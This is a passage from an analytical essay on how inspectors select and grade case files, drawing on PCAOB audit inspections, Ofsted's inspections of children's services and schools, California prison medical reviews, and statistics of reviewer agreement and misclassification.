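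The PCAOB was aware of this limitation a decade ago. Whitehouse (2015) reported that its chairman at the time, James Doty, had asked whether choosing some audits at random would give a better idea of how widespread deficiencies were. Franzel described a project in which the PCAOB's economists and inspectors were working out what statistical methods could show about quality across all of a firm's audits. The PCAOB now picks some audits at random and could in principle analyse them separately, but with only a few at each firm, the estimates would be imprecise. If two out of ten randomly chosen audits were deficient, the 95% interval for the firm's overall rate would run from about 3% to 56%.

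### Children chosen for variety

Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's social care in England, relies much more on purposive selection. Its inspectors judge how well each local authority protects children at risk of harm, looks after those in its care and supports young people who have left care. They follow Ofsted's framework, *Inspecting local authority children's services* (2017, last updated in March 2026). A standard inspection usually involves four social care inspectors and takes two weeks on site. An authority with good previous grades usually has a one-week "short" inspection with the same scope.

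Inspectors get almost all their evidence by looking at the experiences of individual children. They meet the social worker or other practitioner who works with the child and go through the child's electronic record. They also read some records that carers keep and some records of supervision, the meetings in which managers and social workers discuss cases.

When choosing children, inspectors consider age, sex, disability, ethnicity, school attendance and achievement. They consider children at risk from different forms of abuse, neglect or exploitation. The sample must include children the authority thinks may be vulnerable to exploitation and children who have gone missing from home, care or education. Inspectors also look at the type of placement, such as living with relatives, outside the authority's area, or at home under a care order. They include at least one child from a large sibling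 group and, where the authority has delegated some of its work, children the outside provider supports. They may add children because of something in the data, such as a long delay.

Across these cases, inspectors test ten kinds of decision, including whether to offer early help, whether to investigate possible harm and whether to remove a child from home. They generally judge practice from the last six months, but may read further back to understand how a child reached their current situation. A specialist inspector also examines up to three fostering households and up to three adopting ones, including a recently assessed foster carer and a recently assessed adopter.

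Inspectors choose some of the children from the authority's own audits, in which its managers review a case and assess the quality of the work. The authority sends a list of the audits it has completed in the past six months, and the lead inspector usually selects up to 12 of them. For each child, the authority provides the audit and the assessment, plan, chronology and supervision record from the time of the audit. It also provides later versions of the plan and supervision record, so inspectors can see whether the audit led to any change. They then examine the practice in these cases on site. If they agree with the authority's assessment, they usually collect less new evidence in that part of the inspection.

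Ofsted also encourages authorities to offer examples of good practice from their audits. Inspectors can use these to learn what the authority considers good work and whether its standard is high enough. But an authority could produce a few excellent cases even if most of its work were poor, so inspectors should give these examples no weight when deciding what is typical.

Authorities graded inadequate for practice receive between four and six monitoring visits before a full reinspection. Two inspectors usually spend two days on each visit. They closely examine the cases of up to six children, using cases that the authority has audited, to see how well its auditing works. To check what they find, they look at a wider sample of other cases, usually from the last three months. They note the case numbers of both groups so they can refer back to them on later visits.

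This method cannot produce an error rate, because inspectors do not grade individual pieces of work and so have no passes and failures to count. Even if they did, the rate in the sample could not be used to estimate the rate among all children, because inspectors choose children for their characteristics and nobody knows how likely any other child was to be chosen. When inspectors grade an authority as "good", they mean that the evidence as a whole fits that grade best, not that a particular share of children received good help.

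A single case can still show that the authority let a child at risk of exploitation wait months for an assessment, and one failure that serious may be enough to justify action. If inspectors find the same weakness in the cases of babies, disabled teenagers and children living far from home, and in the work of several teams, it is unlikely to be confined to one part of the service. Finding it in such varied cases is more convincing than finding it in the same number of similar ones. Finding no problems is weaker evidence, particularly about how common minor faults are.

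An authority can audit many more cases than four inspectors can read in two weeks. If the inspectors re-examine some of those audits and show that they are accurate, they can rely on the authority's results for all the audited cases. Twelve is a small number for this, however. Even if the inspectors chose the 12 audits at random and agreed with every one, they could rule out only a disagreement rate above about 22%, or above about 39% with six audits. The authority also decided which cases to audit, and an audit may improve the case, since the social worker will probably fix whatever the auditor found. The wider sample on monitoring visits is a sensible safeguard because it can include children whose cases no manager has audited.

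On a short inspection, Ofsted's inspectors prepare on the assumption that "this is a good local authority" and may quickly close a line of enquiry if the authority already understands a weakness and is dealing with it. This resembles NCQA's rule of stopping after eight clean files. Because NCQA's number is fixed, outsiders can work out how often a mediocre health plan would pass. Nobody can calculate this for a mediocre local authority, because Ofsted's inspectors decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

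In Ofsted's *Inspection of local authority children's services framework implementation review* (2019), some inspectors worried that teams of the same size would see a smaller proportion of the cases in a large authority than in a small one. Ofsted decided to send five social care inspectors instead of four to the largest authorities. The proportion itself matters little once the number of cases is large, but a large authority probably has more teams and offices, and inspectors who miss half of them will not know how those teams work. Ofsted also tested its grades by asking other inspectors to judge the same evidence again. This could show whether inspectors weigh evidence consistently, but not whether a different set of children would have led to a different grade.

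### Six pupils from the school's list

Ofsted began using case sampling in schools under its 2025 inspection framework. Under Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026), which applies from 7 September 2026, the lead inspector asks school leaders in a planning call for a list of pupils who are disadvantaged, have special educational needs or disabilities, are or were known to children's social care, or face other barriers to learning or wellbeing. The Key's *Case sampling*, a guide for school leaders, gives the deadline for this list as 8am on the first day of the inspection.

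Inspectors select about six or more pupils from the list. They always include a child with an education, health and care plan (a legal document that sets out support for a child with substantial needs), a child known to social care and a child who attracts extra funding for disadvantage, if the school has such pupils. They also include pupils from any other group that leaders consider significant in their school. Inspectors visit these pupils in lessons, look at their work, talk to them where possible and speak to the staff who know them. They may add more pupils as the inspection goes on.

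The guide calls this a "representative sample", which can only mean that it covers the main groups on the list, because six pupils are too few to represent a school statistically and the list leaves out pupils with no identified need. The method seems well suited to checking whether pupils receive the support their records describe. Generalising from the six to the typical pupil would be a mistake, and inspectors use lesson visits, surveys and conversations with other pupils to get a wider view.

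School leaders have more influence over this sample than local authorities have over most of theirs. Ofsted (2025) confirmed that, in the new inspections, inspectors agree the choice of pupils with the school on the first day. The Key points out that some children will be absent, need help to communicate or find it distressing if an inspector singles them out. These are humane reasons to involve the school, but a head teacher could also use them to steer inspectors away from a pupil the school has failed. Inspectors could guard against this simply by recording which pupils they first proposed, which ones leaders asked them to drop and why.

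A harder problem is that the school decides who has a need. If teachers have not noticed that a quiet child cannot read well, the child will be missing from the list, and inspectors would want to find that failure. Ofsted addresses this in part by having inspectors ask how staff identify pupils who need help and, if leaders say they have none, consider why that might be. But a school that has identified half of the pupils it should have will not raise the same suspicion. Inspectors are most likely to find the others when they visit lessons and meet a struggling pupil who is not on the list.

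### Who controls the list and the files

An organisation that supplies the list of cases can leave some off, one that fetches the files can replace awkward ones, and one that knows the selection in advance can tidy up the chosen files. A few substitutions can be enough to change the result. If a tenth of an organisation's files are bad, a random sample of 30 will contain about three of them, and a manager can make the sample look clean by reporting those three as unavailable and sending others. The auditing rule that a lost document counts as a deviation removes that temptation.

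HMCPSI has direct access to the CPS's case management system, so nobody at the CPS has to fetch a file or learn which ones the inspectors have chosen. Inspectors can also use laptops to access case files at the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud.

Reviewers with direct access to files may still depend on the organisation for the list of cases. Inspectors could open any case, but they relied on manual entries by staff to identify those CPS Direct had decided. The PCAOB is better placed because listed companies name their auditors in public documents. An audit firm therefore cannot hide that it carried out a particular audit, although it still creates and keeps the working papers.

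Ofsted's inspectors of children's services get lists from the local authority, but they can also find files themselves. The authority compiles 11 lists of children, families and events, most covering the previous six months, and sends them a day after it learns of the inspection. An Ofsted analyst may query their content. Once on site, each inspector has access to the relevant electronic systems, so an inspector who reads about another child in a supervision record can look up that child too. This access may be as valuable as the formal selection, because the authority cannot predict which files an inspector will open.

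An inspector without direct access can get some of the same protection by asking for the complete list before naming any cases, keeping a dated copy and choosing the cases independently. An organisation that wants to hide cases then has to leave them off the list before it knows which ones will be chosen. The inspector should also ask to see each file as soon as possible after naming it, because any delay gives staff time to change the record.

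### Advance notice

Advance notice of which cases inspectors will read can distort a sample of past decisions much more than notice that an inspection is coming. Staff who know only that inspectors will arrive next week may behave better in the meantime, but they cannot easily repair six months of files. If they also know which cases have been selected, they can concentrate on repairing those few.

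Ofsted usually gives local authorities five working days' notice of an inspection. The lead inspector telephones by 9.30am, normally on a Monday, and the authority sends its lists by 5pm on Tuesday. It may use lists it prepared earlier, with data up to the Wednesday before the call. By Thursday it must supply the documents for the audited cases the lead inspector has selected, and the full team arrives the following Monday. The authority therefore knows up to 12 of the cases for several days before the inspectors can look at them on site.

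Authorities use the notice period to prepare. Directors of children's services told Ofsted in 2019 that they regarded a two-week inspection as lasting three weeks, because they cleared their diaries and gave it their full attention as soon as they got the call. Much of this work is legitimate, such as arranging meetings and supporting staff. In the same review, Ofsted reported that authorities were less able than before to manage the process to "show their best face", because inspectors now spent more time on frontline practice and less in planned meetings. This finding was based on the views of inspectors and directors, and Ofsted did not compare files from before and after notification.

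Notice is longer for monitoring visits, even though these involve authorities that have already failed. Ofsted confirms the calendar month early on but not the exact dates, a point it clarified in 2022, according to its *Summary of framework changes*. The lead inspector contacts the authority about ten days before the visit, and two days after that contact the authority learns which audited cases to send. The long notice is easier to defend if the visits are mainly meant to help the authority improve. But it makes the cases that the authority knows about in advance weaker evidence of ordinary practice, which is another reason to value the wider sample.

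When a school is inspected without notice, the lead inspector normally telephones about 15 minutes before arriving. This suits an inspector who wants to observe what happens in classrooms. In a review of old records, keeping the choice of cases secret matters more than keeping the date secret.

KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, knew that the PCAOB would inspect it every year, but was not supposed to know which audits the inspectors would choose. Inspectors had found deficiencies in a high proportion of the KPMG audits they reviewed, and the firm was under pressure to improve. It recruited staff from the PCAOB, and senior people responsible for audit quality at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of those audits, after KPMG had already issued its audit reports, to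 reduce the chance that inspectors would find deficiencies. In June 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, issued an order against KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in internal training exams.

The PCAOB had chosen the audits itself, as an inspector should, and given the firm no say. But once KPMG's staff had the lists, they could make the selected files better than the rest. Suppose that 40% of a firm's audits are deficient, and that staff hide the problems in half of the deficient audits they expect inspectors to read. The inspectors will find a rate of about 20%, and reading more files from the leaked list will not bring them closer to 40%. Random selection would not help either, because the selected files would no longer be typical once staff had improved them.

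Inspectors can look for signs that staff improved the records before an inspection by comparing the date of each decision with the date its record was last changed. This is easy if an electronic system logs every edit, provided the organisation cannot alter the log. Inspectors can also add a few unannounced cases on the day and compare them with those the organisation had time to prepare. If the files named in advance are much better, they are probably a poor guide to the rest.

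### Cases that never reach the list

Suppose a teacher emails a local authority to report a bruised child, and nobody opens the message. The authority has no assessment, plan or decision on record, so it has no file for an inspector to read. This may be its worst failure of the year, but an inspector could read every file without learning about it.

A case can go missing at other stages too. Staff may open the message and decide to do nothing, without recording it as a formal referral. They may accept the referral but never assign it to a social worker. Or they may handle the case normally but give it the wrong code or date, so it is left off the list an analyst produces.

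Ofsted's lists cover several of these possibilities. Inspectors ask for all referrals and for all contacts that the authority received in the previous six months. A contact is any approach to the service about a child, so the list of contacts should include those that staff closed without further action. Inspectors also ask for every social worker's caseload and the number of open cases that are not allocated to anyone. After a focused visit, which is a two-day inspection of one part of the service, Ofsted can demand priority action from an authority. Its examples of grounds for doing so include unrecognised or unallocated cases.

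The list of contacts is the most important list for finding lost cases, but it may also be one of the least reliable. Ofsted acknowledges that some authorities do not record contacts on their main system, and it allows them to produce the data in whatever way suits them. If some data are unavailable, the authority has to show in another way that its managers have sufficient oversight of the issue.

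Inspectors can find some gaps by comparing the lists. Ofsted asks authorities to use the same identifier for a child on every list. If a child became the subject of a child protection plan last month, inspectors would also expect to find the child among the recent enquiries into possible harm. If the child is missing, the authority may have skipped a step or compiled a list badly. Inspectors can also check whether the social workers' caseloads and the unallocated cases add up to the number of open cases. These comparisons cannot reveal a child who is on none of the lists.

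To find such a child, inspectors have to start with records from outside the organisation. Auditors check a record against the event it describes to test whether the event happened, and trace an event to its record to test whether the records are complete. For children's services, an inspector could draw a random sample from the police force's log of notifications sent to the authority and look for each one in the list of contacts. Schools' safeguarding records and hospital admissions could be used in the same way. At CPS Direct, inspectors could start from police custody records and check whether each request for a charging decision appears among the unit's cases.

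Suppose an inspector draws 30 police notifications and finds 27 of them on the authority's list, which suggests that the list covers about 90% of police notifications. If the list contains 900 contacts and covers other sources equally well, the authority should have recorded about 1,000 (900 ÷ 0.9), so roughly 100 are missing. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, with a 95% interval for the true total of about 920 to 1,225. Even without a precise figure, the inspector has reason enough to ask what happened to the three named children whose notifications the authority cannot find. The answers may reveal a cause, such as a shared mailbox that nobody checked over a holiday.

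The list probably does not cover every source equally well. Police forces probably send notifications through an established channel, while a neighbour might leave a voicemail. A list that includes nearly all police notifications could still omit many calls from the public, so inspectors should check the list against more than one source. The outside log also has to be independent. If the police compile their log from the authority's acknowledgements, any notification that the authority overlooked will be missing from both.

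Ofsted's inspectors can also start from other outside sources. They see complaints and whistleblowers' reports, and they ask for the rapid reviews that follow serious incidents involving children. They may also speak to Cafcass, which represents children's interests in the family courts and may know how the authority has responded to referrals. An inspector can pick a child's case from any of these sources and check when the authority first heard about the child and what it recorded. These cases are a biased sample, because they come to light when something has gone wrong or somebody has complained. They can prove that the list has gaps, but inspectors can't use them to estimate how many cases are missing.

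## How reviewers grade a decision from its file

Inspectors can decide whether a file passes by answering fixed yes-or-no questions about it, or an expert can read the whole case and judge how well staff handled it. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same organisation. Both produce some wrong grades, and reading more files does not correct them.

### Two teams in California's prisons

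California's Office of the Inspector General, an independent state body, inspects medical care in the state's adult prisons and uses both methods. Its *Medical Inspection Methodology* assigns the work to separate teams. Physicians and nurse consultants carry out *case reviews*. In a comprehensive review, they follow one patient's care over six months, note each contact between the patient and the health service, and record any medical errors, which they call deficiencies. They read 20 such cases at most prisons, 25 at those with more high-risk patients, and 30 at the California Health Care Facility in Stockton, which treats prisoners with the most severe and long-term needs. They also do reviews of just one aspect of care, such as the response to an emergency.

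Registered nurses do the *compliance tests*. For most questions, they check about 25 to 30 records and mark each one yes or no. The percentage of yes answers is the score for that question, and the average across questions is the score for an area of care, such as diagnostic services. A score above 85% is proficient, 75% to 85% is adequate and anything lower is inadequate. The case reviewers use the same three ratings, but they agree on a rating by weighing the deficiencies they found instead of calculating a percentage.

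Analysts without clinical training select most of the files for case review, and reviewers do not choose any of their own. The analysts follow a fixed protocol and use filters to find patients with complex needs, such as those with uncontrolled diabetes or a recent hospital stay.

Until recently, the Inspector General combined the case review and compliance results into one rating for each prison. In the seventh round of inspections, from November 2022 to August 2025, each prison received a separate rating for each. According to the California Office of the Inspector General's *Summary and Trend Analysis of the OIGs Seventh Cycle of Medical Inspections* (2026), 23 of the 31 prisons (74.2%) were adequate on case review and eight (25.8%) were adequate on compliance. At least 15 prisons were therefore adequate on case review but not on compliance.

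The teams rated diagnostic services, which include blood tests and scans, very differently. Clinicians passed 29 of the 31 prisons and the compliance nurses passed five, according to the California Office of the Inspector General's *Medical Inspections Unit Fact Sheet* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from letters. Doctors who sign off a test result must also send the patient a letter about it that contains four elements. Prisons averaged 29.4% for timely and complete letters about laboratory results and 7.8% for letters about pathology results. A doctor who spots an abnormal result and changes the treatment the same day, but forgets the letter, fails the compliance test despite making a good clinical decision.

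A letter that is on time but lacks one element fails just as a missing letter does. For the eighth round, the Inspector General split some of these compound tests so that readers can see which part failed.

The teams can disagree about the same prison, as they did at the Stockton facility. In the California Office of the Inspector General's *California Health Care Facility Cycle 7 Medical Inspection Report* (2026), both overall ratings were inadequate, but clinicians passed the prison in six of the ten areas they assessed, while the compliance nurses passed it in three of their ten. Seven areas were assessed by both teams. Clinicians praised the prison's nurses for continuing the medication of patients who transferred in or out, but the compliance nurses found that patients often received medication late when it was newly ordered, for a chronic condition, or prescribed on leaving hospital.

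The case reviews at Stockton are also hard to reduce to one number. Physicians rated 26 of their 31 comprehensive cases (84%) adequate. Across all 67 cases, comprehensive and narrow, the clinicians found 769 deficiencies in 2,222 events. They thought 162 of the deficiencies were serious enough to be likely to contribute to harm if not corrected, but found none that had already harmed a patient. An inspector could truthfully report that most patients received adequate care, that staff made serious errors or that nobody came to harm.

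The Inspector General argues that inspectors need both methods because a case review shows how well staff treated patients, and compliance tests can show why they did badly. Emergency care had the lowest pass rate on case review, with 18 of 31 prisons adequate. Prisons averaged 10.8% on the test of emergency drills and 27.6% on the test of emergency bags and treatment carts. The Inspector General suggests that poor preparation led to poor clinical decisions. This is plausible, but the average drill score was so low that many of the 18 prisons that passed case review must have done badly on drills too. Comparing the drill scores of those 18 with those of the 13 that failed would be a better test.

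The teams are also hard to compare because their files are chosen differently. Case reviewers read the files of patients with complex needs, while the compliance nurses use a separate sample for each question. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of patients. Both teams would have to grade the same files to isolate the effect of the grading method.

### What counts as a good decision

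Suppose a judge correctly refuses a claim for disability benefits but never discusses a report from the claimant's own doctor. Whether the file passes depends on how the agency defines quality.

This file would probably fail the Social Security Administration's requirement that decisions comply with policy. The agency's *Quality Assurance Unit (QAU) Sample Case Reviews* (2016), which covers first decisions by state examiners, tells reviewers to check that staff looked into every impairment the claimant alleged and contacted the claimant's treating doctors. Reviewers then check whether the written explanation covers all the impairments and weighs the medical opinions.

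The Board of Veterans' Appeals has the strictest definition on paper, because a decision must be "deficiency free". How strict this is in practice depends on what the Board counts as a deficiency. According to a 2002 Board report cited by Ho and colleagues, reviewers counted errors that would have determined the outcome on appeal. By that test, the file passes unless the missing discussion would have led a court to reverse the refusal or send it back.

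The Merit Systems Protection Board assesses several elements of a judge's work. Its reviewers could rate a judge well for identifying the issues and for citations, but poorly for considering the evidence, without declaring the decision right or wrong.

An all-or-nothing definition becomes harder to meet as the number of elements grows. If a decision has ten elements and staff get each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, 82% of decisions will have no deficiency. An inspectorate that averages scores across its questions, as California's does for compliance, would report 98% for the same files.

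Reviewers also need a *standard of review*, a rule for how much they should defer to the person who made the decision. They might ask "Could a reasonable person have decided this?" or, more strictly, "Would I have decided this?" In the strictest version, *re-performance*, the reviewer decides the case again from the same information and compares the two answers.

Suppose an organisation made 100 decisions. No reasonable person could have made five of them. Another 30 were close calls, on which competent people would split evenly. The other 65 were clear and correct, but in ten of those, staff reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The failure rate could then be any of the following:

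| Question the reviewer asks | Grading the result only | Grading the reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reasonable person have decided this? | 5% | 15% |
| Would I have decided this? | 20% | 30% |

The stricter question adds 15 failures because the reviewer disagrees with about half of the close calls. Another reviewer would fail a different 15, so these decisions are not errors in any useful sense. Ho and colleagues warn that a strict standard can lead reviewers to replace the decision-maker's judgement with their own on matters where reasonable people differ.

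However, a lenient standard can hide serious inconsistency between decision-makers. Ho and colleagues mention two Social Security judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants, who granted benefits in 89% and 19% of their cases. A reviewer who read the decisions one at a time might find nearly all of them defensible. The reviewer would have to compare the judges to notice that a claimant's chance of success depended heavily on which one heard the case. Ho and colleagues treat such inconsistency as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of bad decisions, because it may mean that some judges misunderstand the policy or that the policy is ambiguous.

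A third standard is to predict whether an appeal court would overturn the decision. Ho and colleagues consider this a sensible starting point, since decision-makers respect the courts' authority and the standard should lead to fewer appeals. But courts in different regions may differ in strictness, and courts often defer to an agency on the facts. A reviewer who copies that deference will miss factual mistakes. Prediction also draws the reviewer's attention to the outcome. A judge who misapplies two parts of a five-part test but still reaches the right answer will pass, and may get the next case wrong by making the same mistakes.

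Whatever standard an agency chooses, Ho and colleagues want it to publish the precise criteria and stick to them. At one agency they discuss, the standard weakened although nobody had formally changed it. Managers like to see accuracy rise, and reviewers may gradually become more forgiving under that pressure. Some of the improvement in California may also reflect a change in how reviewers rate cases. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, inadequate ratings on case review fell from 90 to 55, which the Inspector General regards as real progress in clinical care. But proficient ratings also fell, from 44 to 19. Care may have become more uniform, or reviewers may have become more inclined to choose the middle rating. The Inspector General could check by mixing some old files, with the dates removed, into the current reviewers' work.

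### How often reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers read the same file and give different grades, at least one grade depends on who the reviewer was. Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa* (κ), which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each fail ten of 100 files, and five files are on both lists. They agree on 90 files, the five that both failed and the 85 that both passed. If each had picked ten files at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Agreement on 90% of files is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviewers agree on only five of the 15 files that at least one of them failed.

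Much of the evidence comes from reviews of hospital deaths. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer challenged widely quoted estimates of how many patients die from medical errors. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a trade press account, describes their study, in which 14 specialists in internal medicine produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. Hayward and Hofer put the reliability of the ratings at 0.34 with two reviewers, on a scale where 0 means the ratings are all noise. The ratings implied that about 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best possible care. After allowing for how ill the patients were and for the scatter in the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% would have lived for another three months in good cognitive health.

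A reply in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), pointed out that the 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in the earlier study Hayward and Hofer questioned. This is a fair point, because reviewers can disagree about individual deaths and still arrive at a similar overall rate. But similar rates do not show that either is correct, because two groups of doctors who share a habit of blaming, or excusing, their colleagues will also produce them.

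A much larger English study found better agreement, though it was still modest. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues had 67 experienced doctors review 3,400 deaths, 100 from each of 34 hospital organisations. The doctors had a day's training, written guidance and a structured form. They judged 3.6% of the deaths to be more likely than not avoidable. A second doctor reviewed a random 486 of the files, and kappa was 0.45 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.66). If both doctors found avoidable deaths at the overall rate of 3.6%, a kappa of 0.45 means that when one called a death avoidable, the other agreed slightly less than half the time. They would still have agreed on about 96% of the files, because most deaths were clearly unavoidable.

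The proportion of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Hogan and colleagues did not attribute the fall to better care alone. The patients in the later files appeared sicker, the wording of a question had changed slightly, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise each other.

Averaging several reviewers' ratings makes the result more reliable. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the usual formula for *k* reviewers is:

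reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hogan and colleagues state that high reliability requires five or more reviewers for each record, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for five reviewers when *r* is 0.45. Other studies found lower reliability for a single reviewer. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each death for preventability from 0 to 100, and the reliability of one reviewer was 0.14. The study reports 0.68 for four reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.39 from the usual formula.

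Reviewers tend to agree more about whether something happened than about whether somebody should have prevented it. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee examined the same records twice. Agreement was good on whether care had injured the patient (an "adverse event") and only fair on whether the injury was preventable. The committee also found more adverse events the second time.

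*Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch study, allows a rough comparison between fixed questions and judgement. Reviewers first screened records for set warning signs, called triggers, and then judged whether an adverse event had occurred. At each stage, a second reader who did not know the first one's answers checked about 10% of the records. When one reader found a trigger, the other agreed 97.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% for an adverse event. When one reader found no trigger or no adverse event, the other agreed about 75% of the time in both cases.

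Fixed questions do not guarantee agreement either. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* reports a kappa of 0.5 for whether a record contained any trigger. Kappa was only 0.63 even when the same nurse screened the record both times, though there were only 12 such cases, too few for a precise figure. Even a simple compliance question can be hard to answer consistently when the answer is hundreds of pages into a file.

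### Knowing how the case turned out

Reviewers usually read a file after the outcome is known, and a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that people should have seen it coming.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments with students. The students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and they knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Those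 who were asked said they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway.

Experts show the same bias. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues took 21 real cases in which a patient had suffered an injury related to anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care. The outcome had a statistically significant effect on the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

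The anaesthetists showed this bias even though they were applying a lenient standard, which was whether the care was reasonable and prudent. The effects on professional judgement were large, and they came from information that the original decision-makers could not have had. Reviews of hospital deaths are especially exposed to this bias because every reviewer knows that the patient died. Hogan and colleagues also acknowledge that their reviewers could easily have looked up a hospital's published death rate or known its reputation, and that this may have influenced them.

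### How wrong grades change the failure rate

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake: they can pass an unsound decision or fail a sound one. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of unsound decisions that they fail, and *specificity* is the proportion of sound decisions that they pass. The failure rate that an inspector should expect to observe is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

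The table applies this to two organisations, each with 1,000 decisions and its own reviewers.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are really unsound | 50 (5%) | 300 (30%) |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 20% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Unsound decisions that reviewers fail | 30 | 60 |
| Sound decisions that reviewers fail | 95 | 7 |
| Observed failure rate | 12.5% | 6.7% |

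Organisation B makes six times as many unsound decisions as A but appears almost twice as good. These results come from grading all 1,000 files, so sampling does not cause the mistake.

At A, reviewers fail 125 decisions, of which 95 are sound. When faults are rare, even a careful reviewer will produce many false alarms, because there are so many sound decisions to misjudge. If managers at A disciplined staff based on these grades, about three-quarters of the decisions they punished would be sound. At B, nearly all of the 67 failed files deserve to fail, but checking them would not reveal the 240 faulty decisions that reviewers passed.

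An inspector who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.125 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 5%. But the result depends on accurate inputs. If the specificity at A were actually 92%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 8.7%, and if it were 88%, the true rate would be 1%. The correction also magnifies sampling error, doubling the width of A's confidence interval and making B's about five times as wide.

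Kappa does not measure which way reviewers err. If two reviewers like those at A graded the same files and made independent mistakes, their kappa would be about 0.11. For two reviewers like those at B, it would be about 0.12, even though one pair is too harsh on sound decisions and the other is far too lenient on unsound ones. Reviewers could even reach a kappa of 1 by all making the same mistakes.

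Comparisons between organisations are safer if the same reviewers grade all of them using the same standard. If those reviewers fail 60% of unsound decisions and pass 90% of sound ones, a true difference of ten points between two organisations shrinks to five, but the better organisation still scores better on average. Comparing a manager's internal grades with an inspector's is less safe because the two may make different errors. At CPS Direct, the managers' 27% failure rate and the inspectors' 52% are both compatible with a true rate of 40%, if the managers missed many unsound decisions and the inspectors failed quite a few sound ones.

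### Making the grades more reliable

HMCPSI runs regular consistency exercises in which every inspector on a team grades the same subset of files against the same criteria. The inspectors then compare their grades in a meeting chaired by the Head of Inspection and the lead inspector. The exercises continue throughout the file examination, so the team can notice if its standard starts to slip. Senior staff also spot-check inspectors' work and supervise an inspector more closely if their grades regularly differ from the team's.

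These exercises should reduce how much a grade depends on who read the file. They are less useful for showing the grades are correct, because an inspector who disagrees with the team may be the only one who has noticed a fault. HMCPSI also borrows staff from the CPS, normally for two to three years. They know the work well but may share assumptions with the prosecutors whose files they grade. HMCPSI could make the exercises more informative by having inspectors submit their grades before any discussion and publishing how often they agreed on each question. Readers could then see which percentages in a report depend most on individual judgement.

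Small differences between inspectors can make the overall result much less precise. The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out their effect on industrial inspection in *Some theory on the influence of the inspector and environmental conditions* (1972). The calculation is the same as for files from the same team. If each inspector grades 51 items, and the correlation between grades from the same inspector is only 0.04, the variance of the overall result triples. If three inspectors had each read 50 of the 150 CPS Direct files, the same correlation would have made the sample about as informative as 51 files graded without any inspector effect.

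Deming's remedy was to give each inspector a random share of the items and have all of them grade a few *control items* independently. He and Morris Hansen describe an inspection of buried gas pipes at 640 points by four inspectors, who all examined one hole in every 20. The supervisor compared their results during the work and could stop it to retrain them. Differences between inspectors made no detectable contribution to the error. Corrosion is easier to measure than judgement, but inspectors of case files could copy the design. They would also avoid the common mistake of giving all of an office's files to one inspector, which makes it impossible to tell a poor office from a strict grader.

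Double review, in which two people grade every file, helps only if the rule for combining their grades suits the kind of mistake they make. The next table shows several rules for the reviewers at A and B, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for failing a file | Observed rate at A (true rate 5%) | Observed rate at B (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer fails it | 12.5% | 6.7% |
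| Both of two reviewers fail it | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Either of two reviewers fails it | 22.3% | 12.2% |
| At least two of three reviewers fail it | 5.9% | 3.1% |

Taking the majority view of three reviewers works well at A because each reviewer is right more often than not about both sound and unsound decisions. It makes matters worse at B, where each reviewer catches only one unsound decision in five, so two of them seldom catch the same one. B's reviewers need a clearer standard or better training before adding more reviewers will help.

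Many organisations ask for a second opinion only on files that the first reviewer wants to fail. Hogan and colleagues similarly had an expert discuss every death that a reviewer thought might have been avoidable. Checking only these files protects people from unfair criticism, but it misses unsound decisions that the first reviewer passed. To estimate how many there are, an inspector also has to give a second reviewer a random sample of the passed files.

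Independence is also hard to achieve, because two reviewers will make the same mistake if the file omits a crucial fact or if staff wrote it to satisfy the questions they expected. Reviewers' grades can also be checked against evidence from outside the review. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing how often courts overturn decisions that reviewers had declared free of error with how often they overturn unreviewed ones. Researchers have since made this comparison for the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

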